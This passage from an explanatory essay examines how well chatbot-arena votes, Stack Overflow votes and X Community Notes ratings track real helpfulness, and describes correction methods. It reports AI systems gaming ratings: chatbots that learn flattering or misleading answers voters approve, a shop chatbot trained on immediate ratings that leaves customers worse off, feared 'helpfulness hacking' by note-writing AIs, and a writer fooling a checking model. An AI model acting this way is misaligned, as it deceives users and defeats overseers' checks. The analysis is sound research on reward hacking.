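One explanation for that result is that benchmarks measure abilities, such as solving hard mathematical problems, that have little to do with the questions people bring to an arena. Another is that style control removes some real quality along with the bias, most clearly when it adjusts for length. A cook with the wrong cake pan would get more use from an answer that recalculates every ingredient than from one that says to make a smaller batch, but style control would discount part of the first answer's win because it is longer.

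"Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," Arena writes of its voters, because a chat model has to communicate well. But it worries that a stylish answer can hide errors. That seems right. Bold text is helpful when it marks the three steps a reader must follow, but it makes the error more persuasive when the steps are wrong, and a formula that counts bold phrases counts them the same way in both cases.

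So the raw and adjusted ratings measure different things. The adjusted rating estimates which model people would choose if both answers had the same length and layout. A company that builds a voice assistant should care about that, since its users hear the answers and don't see the layout. Someone who will read the answers on a screen may reasonably prefer the raw rating. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, a model trained by NVIDIA was 21 points ahead of the best model trained by an AI agent in the raw rating, but the two were level with style control. People preferred NVIDIA's model, but most of its lead was associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers, which a competitor could copy without improving anything else.

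Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. If a model's place hardly changes between them, its buyers can worry less about this problem, but they still can't rule out a bias that nobody measured. For example, the style control LMSYS designed doesn't adjust for compliments or a confident tone, both of which can win votes for a wrong answer.

Only an experiment that gave voters the same text in different layouts could settle how much of the effect is causal. The French data weakly suggest that some of it is, because the link with bold text was much weaker in conversations of several turns, as one would expect if people rely less on layout once they have read more. But visitors chose whether to continue, so those who did may differ from the rest in other ways.

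### Votes and facts

In July 2026 Arena published a direct comparison between votes and accuracy. It extracted more than two million claims that could be checked on the web from about 170,000 contests, and had AI search agents estimate how likely each claim was to be true. It then compared the average estimates for the two answers in each contest.

In ordinary chat contests, models made an average of five claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would be entirely true (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The real share is likely to be higher because errors probably cluster in the answers to hard questions, but voters must often be choosing between answers that contain at least one error.

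Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between winning votes and accuracy, and calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lost points as accuracy was given more weight. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok models mostly held steady or rose, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell. Visitors can switch on a combined ranking with a 25% weight on accuracy, but it is off by default.

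This result is compatible with the earlier experiment with planted errors, although it looks worse for voters. In that experiment, annotators who made a choice picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time, but the errors were the only intended difference between the answers. Arena's answers also differ in tone, length, completeness and how well they fit the question, and any of these can affect a vote. Voters sometimes have good reason to prefer the answer that scores lower on accuracy, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, and an average over claims treats a wrong dose and a wrong middle name as equally bad.

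*Search Arena* (2025), by Miroyan and colleagues, analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web, and found that people favoured answers with more citations even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. A reader can see in a second that an answer has eight citations, but needs several minutes to read them. As with insecure code on Stack Overflow, people voted based on what was easy to check.

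### Voters who become harder to please

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether people had changed instead. They used 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Each vote compared fixed versions of two models, and voters could also choose "both are bad".

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

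The researchers explain this with a simple model. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below their standard, and otherwise picks the better one. As standards rise, voters reject more pairs, but which answer is better doesn't change. The votes fit the model well. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month.

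Harder questions could have produced the same pattern, but the rise also appeared with easy English prompts, in each of the seven most common languages, and between changes to the site's interface. The public data label each prompt's difficulty but don't include its text, so a subtle change in what people asked is still possible.

A change in who was voting can't explain everything either. Zihan Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.90 points a month within the same voter, though they identified voters by network address, which a whole office can share. New voters in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than new voters in 2023. The most likely cause is that people got used to better AI, including AI they used elsewhere.

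This is the reverse of the inflation on labour platforms, where ratings rose faster than quality. Voters have no reason to feel guilty about rejecting two anonymous chatbots.

An arena's ranking mostly stays the same after the change, because it depends on comparisons, but the gaps between ratings may shrink a little. Suppose the stronger model wins 65% of decisive votes, and "both are bad" counts as a tie. If there are no other ties, a rise in "both are bad" from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes reduces the gap from 90 points to 81, although neither model has changed.

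Changes in users' standards distort absolute judgements more than comparisons. A company that compares this spring's rate of thumbs-up with last spring's could conclude that a model has declined when only its users' standards have risen. An A/B test avoids this, since both groups of users vote in the same weeks. Across all of Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, although the models improved so much that an average one at the end would have been expected to score 78% against an average one at the start.

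### Testing many versions in private

Developers can rank higher by entering many versions of a model and keeping the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose which scores to make public. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will overstate their true rating, because it is partly luck. The table shows the average overstatement.

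| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |

In March 2026 the gap between first place and 20th was about 56 points, so a 22-point gain could move a model up several places. A rival that entered only one model of the same quality would not get that gain.

New votes on the winning version remove this error. Under Arena's current rules, when a company releases a model it has tested in private, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

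But the 27 versions won't be equally good at winning votes. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 11. The best of the 27 will then appear about 37 points above the average version. About 13 of those points are luck and will disappear with fresh votes. The other 24 will remain, because they reflect a real advantage with voters. That advantage helps users if the winning version explains things more clearly, but not if it just uses more bold text that voters happen to like, and fresh votes won't show which is the case.

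LMArena disputed parts of the paper in 2025, arguing that all developers were free to submit models, so one that chose to run fewer tests than its rivals was not being treated unfairly. This is a better defence against the charge of favouritism than against the charge of inflated scores. A small laboratory may also lack the money to train 27 versions, even if it is free to submit them.

Singh and colleagues also recommended a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores, but Arena has adopted neither. Its current rules allow several private versions, "subject to our system's constraints", and let a developer withdraw one before testing is complete. Arena has changed other rules to be closer to what critics wanted. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* once gave the ten highest-rated models three times the normal weight in the selection of models for a contest. Now public models typically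 have an equal chance of being chosen, and Arena keeps a public list of the ones it has retired.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The different version that developers could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and said it would change its rules.

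The fall of 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning for votes. Some of that gain may have been deserved, because the two versions were different models and some visitors may have had good reasons to prefer the friendlier one. The clearer problem is that the ranking described a product nobody could use. Arena now requires a developer that wants a score for a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

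### What developers gain from the votes themselves

Taking part in an arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received 30%. They also trained a model with and without such data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from the site's prompts, was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% with them. Another AI model judges that test, so the result doesn't show how many human votes the model would win after the training.

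Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models. This can help users, because the prompts show developers what people ask for, but it can also lead developers to train a model to suit the tastes of the voters who will rate it.

*RSI Arena* measured the effect with human voters. Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, spent up to six days turning the same base language model into an assistant. People then compared the assistants in a blind arena. Each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it.

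With style control, eight of the ten models gained ground on NVIDIA's version, and the median gain was 28 points. Their scores on tests of ability hardly changed, and the changes that did occur had no clear relation to the gains in votes (a correlation of −0.19). The model that gained most went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

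Much of that gain may be real. Sixty-one tokens is two or three sentences, which is too short for many questions. Style control had also already adjusted for length, though a single coefficient may not fully correct for such a large change. Another model became more dangerous in the second round, as its score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Ordinary votes would be unlikely to reflect this change because few visitors ask for help with a crime.

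The agents got the votes and the extra three days together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The second round's ratings also come from only 1,096 votes across 11 models. Still, Yue Huang and colleagues give the clearest public example of models gaining votes without any matching gain in measured ability.

### A lead of one or two votes

First place can depend on very few votes. Jenny Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough, which is one or two votes out of 50,000.

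The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so their result is a worst case. Losing a few votes at random would rarely change the leader. For a model with 2,000 contests against similar opponents, removing one vote moves its rating by only about a sixth of a point, or up to a third if the vote was a surprising loss to a much weaker model. One or two votes can therefore change the leader only when the top two models are less than about a point apart. But leading models are often close, and a company will still advertise a first place won by half a point.

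Rankings from AI judges were about as fragile as those from crowds. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons with expert annotators and carefully written questions, were notably more stable. People can also deliberately change a ranking with a fairly small number of dishonest votes.

If two models' rank spreads overlap, their order in the ranking is weak evidence of which one people prefer. Price, or a test on the buyer's own questions, is a better basis for choosing between them.

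## Can votes be collected and checked so that they follow helpfulness more closely?

Developers can check votes against a sample of expert verdicts, and can also change how they collect or combine the votes. Either approach may work well on current answers but stop working once a model has trained on the improved score.

### Correcting a score with a judged sample

Suppose experts judge a random sample of a chatbot's answers, and the developer compares their verdicts with the votes. Voters approved 80% of the helpful answers and 40% of the unhelpful ones. If approval across all answers is 62%, then 55% of them are helpful, because 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 40% = 62%. In general,

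share of helpful answers = (approval − u) / (h − u)

where h is the approval rate for helpful answers and u the rate for unhelpful ones. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade answers, but it works for any judge who makes mistakes, including a crowd.

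Now the developer trains the chatbot on the votes, and approval rises to 70%. If the old approval rates still hold, 75% of answers are now helpful, a big improvement. Then experts judge a sample of the new answers.

| | Before training | After training, old rates | After training, fresh check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of all answers | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Approval of helpful answers (h) | 80% | 80% (assumed) | 85% |
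| Approval of unhelpful answers (u) | 40% | 40% (assumed) | 60% |
| Share of helpful answers | 55% | 75% | 40% |

The chatbot has become less helpful. It learned to write unhelpful answers that voters like, which raised u from 40% to 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer this formula to newer ones because it can stay unbiased when new answers differ from the judged sample. But that holds only while h and u stay the same, and training on votes tends to change them, so the developer has to repeat the check after every round of optimisation.

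A developer that has experts check new answers has almost no need for the formula. If the experts judge 200 new answers picked at random and find 80 helpful, the developer can estimate the helpful share directly at about 40%, give or take 7 points. Putting the approval rates h and u from the same 200 answers into the formula would give a margin of about 24 points, even with unlimited votes, because dividing by the small gap between h and u magnifies every error. The formula is most useful when a company measures h and u once and applies them to many votes on the same model, for instance to compare topics. Even then, the rates can drift as users become harder to please, though the company could detect some of that drift by collecting votes on an older model that it keeps unchanged.

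### Allowing for position and earlier votes

Liu and colleagues used Stack Exchange data to develop Counterfactual Voting Adjustment, which tries to remove the advantage an answer gets from a high position on the page and from earlier upvotes. The method estimates how strongly each affects voters, then calculates how often people would have approved of the same answer, averaged over many possible positions and voting histories.

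In effect, the method gives a vote more weight when the answer's position or earlier votes made that vote less likely. In one small example, two answers each get three upvotes, but one is always at the top of the page and the other always second. The method estimates the quality of the top answer at 0.466 and that of the second at 0.486. In another example, two answers in the same position each get three upvotes and three downvotes. The answer whose upvotes all came first gets the lower estimate, because its downvotes came while upvotes were still in the majority.

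Nobody knows the true quality of the answers on Stack Exchange, so the researchers instead measured how positive the comments under an answer were and how helpful GPT-4o rated it. In about three-quarters of the 120 communities, the corrected ranking beat both net votes and an older method that corrects only for herding, by either measure.

The corrected ranking still agreed only weakly with GPT-4o's ratings. In the politics community, the ranking and GPT-4o put two answers to the same question in the same order about 54% of the time with net votes and 63% with the correction. On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, the correction raised this only from 55% to 57%. The two measures are also not independent, because GPT-4o read the comments before rating the answers. If neither the commenters nor GPT-4o noticed that some code was insecure, neither measure would penalise it.

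Liu and colleagues tested the method only by re-ranking existing answers, and did not train a model on the corrected scores. A model trained on them would still learn voters' other tastes, such as a liking for a confident tone, which style control doesn't remove either.

### Asking after the outcome is known

Finding out how advice turned out for real people takes time, and it would be wrong to let them act on bad advice just to train a chatbot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a language model to simulate what the user would do and what would happen next. The evaluator saw this simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

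Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims influence that guess. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false promise disappoints the user and gets a low rating.

The main experiment was a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three to choose from. Only the chatbot could see a table of their features. The researchers scored each result by how well the customer did:

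- A customer who bought nothing got 0.
- A customer who bought a product without the required feature got −1.
- A customer who bought a suitable product got the lowest suitable price divided by the price they paid. Paying $800 when $600 would have been enough gives 0.75.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' average score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When the researchers used simulated hindsight instead, both satisfaction and the customers' scores rose.

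The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customers' average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

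A thumbs-up button would have recorded the first row and shown hardly any difference between the chatbots.

The most important test of this method is to optimise models against the changed feedback, and the researchers did this with both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. But the training feedback came from a simulated user, and the chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect on sycophancy outside the shop was also small. On TrustLLM, a public test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight feedback and rose to 0.700 with immediate ratings.

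The shop also had a table of true features, so the simulation could show whether a television had 8K resolution, but no such table exists for someone deciding whether to leave a job. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation do limited harm, because the chatbot can't influence them by deceiving the user. That is a good argument about deception, but a chatbot can benefit from a mistake without deceiving anyone. For example, if the simulation overestimates how well career changes turn out, training will reward advice to resign.

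### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system, Community Notes, doesn't simply average these ratings. It predicts each one as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and iᵤ is how much more generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms can't explain. A computer estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on how anyone votes in elections, but the viewpoint it finds usually matches the divide between left and right. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X shows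 a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met.

In an invented example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. A partisan note averages 0.9 from one side and 0.1 from the other. This gives it a slant of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of 0.3, which is too low to qualify. A second note averages 0.7 from both sides, so it has no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.5. If nine in ten raters belong to the side that favors the partisan note, that note has the higher plain average, 0.82 against 0.70, but only the second note qualifies.

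The real system also reduces the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it multiplies the unexplained approval by roughly k/(k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. The second note would therefore need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which experts checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines that had passed and found 97% of them entirely accurate. So notes that win agreement across viewpoints can also be accurate, even on a contentious subject.

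The drawback is that X shows only 9% of notes, according to Laprevotte. Of about 530,000 notes that failed only on the helpfulness score, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections. A developer who trained a model to treat every unpublished note as bad would teach it to misjudge many good ones.

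Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters. When every rater judged every note, the system missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down good notes, the system approved no helpful notes. Real raters who do this may be rarer or easier to catch, but the simulations suggest that a small group can block a note more easily than a small majority can get one approved.

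Laprevotte proposes showing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have shown 35,945 that X did not. A sample of raters chosen to represent the population judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule selected. But the replay used fixed data, and people might write or rate notes differently if they knew about the new rule.

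For chat models, the method could reduce one kind of sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with every user can get a thumbs-up from each, because each sees a different answer. It would do worse if people with opposing views rated the same answer. But the viewpoint term removes only the effect of tastes that divide raters. If both sides like long answers and a confident tone, those qualities will still raise the score.

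### Notes written to win ratings

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, while people still do the rating. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) had suggested also training the AI writers on the ratings. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft and combine the predictions into a helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward. The researchers, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warned that the AI might learn to write persuasive but false notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or that all its notes might drift towards the same bland, inoffensive style.

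*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports mostly encouraging results from an early field test, which compared 1,614 notes that an AI system wrote over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, but the gap was modest. Raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the other cases.

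Raters could also say what was wrong with a note. Among those who criticized a note, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. Nearly equal shares called the notes incorrect, at 24% for AI notes and 23% for human notes. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie more in tone and sources than in accuracy, though its notes also drew less criticism in total. An outside service that grades news sources rated the AI's sources somewhat higher, so at least part of the praise was deserved. The AI notes were also a third longer, and the main comparison didn't adjust for length.

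Li and Bakker's system used little optimisation beyond a filter based on predicted ratings. X's own AI, the Community Writer, uses much more. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, explain that one of its two writing models was trained on what people had previously found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and the system keeps the one it predicts will be received best. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After a note is published, another model monitors its ratings and deletes the note if it appears to be failing.

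In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the raters' judgments. That is impressive for a system designed to win ratings, and it is the closest example here to a large, real test of a viewpoint-adjusted score under optimisation. But the paper measures success by ratings, speed and views, with no separate check of whether the notes are true. The 97% figure comes from before AI systems could write notes, so, like the old approval rates in the worked example, it may no longer hold. Experts would have to judge a sample of the new notes to find out.

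Human writers provide some protection against uniform notes, since 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI-proposed note. The AI writers are less varied. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six that dominate the system.

X also lets raters suggest changes to notes written by an AI, which then revises them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 of these notes. The AI most often adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. A writer can't learn from a "not helpful" vote that the main claim is wrong. However, X showed these notes less often than ordinary ones, partly because too few people took part. The improvement was also, again, measured by ratings.

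### Checks that approval can't override

Some properties of an answer can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, such as whether code passes its tests or a quotation appears in the cited source. A developer can add the result of such a check to the vote score, or count votes only for answers that pass.

Suppose a coding answer gets 2 points for passing its tests, plus its predicted vote score. A broken answer with a vote score of 7 then beats a working answer with a vote score of 4, by 7 points to 6. With a gate, the broken answer gets zero points, whatever its vote score. A bigger bonus would fix this case, but if vote scores have no upper limit, no bonus is big enough for every case. Meta's weighted sum of hearts, helpfulness and safety had the same weakness, because more hearts could make up for lower helpfulness and safety.

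On Stack Overflow, the insecure answers about Java averaged 14 points and the secure ones 5. Even with a 5-point bonus for secure code, the average secure answer would have scored lower. A site could instead remove every answer that contains a known security weakness and let votes rank the rest. Programmers would then vote on which answer is clearest or easiest to use, which they are well placed to judge.

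X's note-writing systems already include checks of this kind. An AI account can publish notes only if at least 95% of its latest 50 notes had working links. The Community Writer also compares screenshots of the post and the source. If a note says a photo is old, the source must contain the same photo. When people help revise a note, a model estimates the draft's accuracy before anyone rates it.

These gates operate while a system is optimising for ratings, but Miller and colleagues don't report how much the gates improve accuracy. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the note, and people who compared search-based chatbots on Arena often rewarded citations like that. The screenshot check is harder to satisfy, but an AI model carries it out, and a writer under enough pressure to pass might learn to fool that model.

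A model can also pass a fact check by making no factual claims, so the gate has to require some content too. For the cake question, it could require the area of both pans and check the arithmetic, which would fail both wrong and evasive answers.

Even a perfect gate would not prevent all the damage from votes. In the substance-and-style example, training on votes made answers less helpful even though substance rose, so a rule against losing substance would have changed nothing. To prevent that decline, the gate would also have to limit padding and compliments, and somebody would have to decide how much of each to allow.

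Answers to many questions contain little that can be checked. If someone asks whether to leave their job, a fact check can confirm the notice period and the rules on unemployment benefits, but not whether they should resign.
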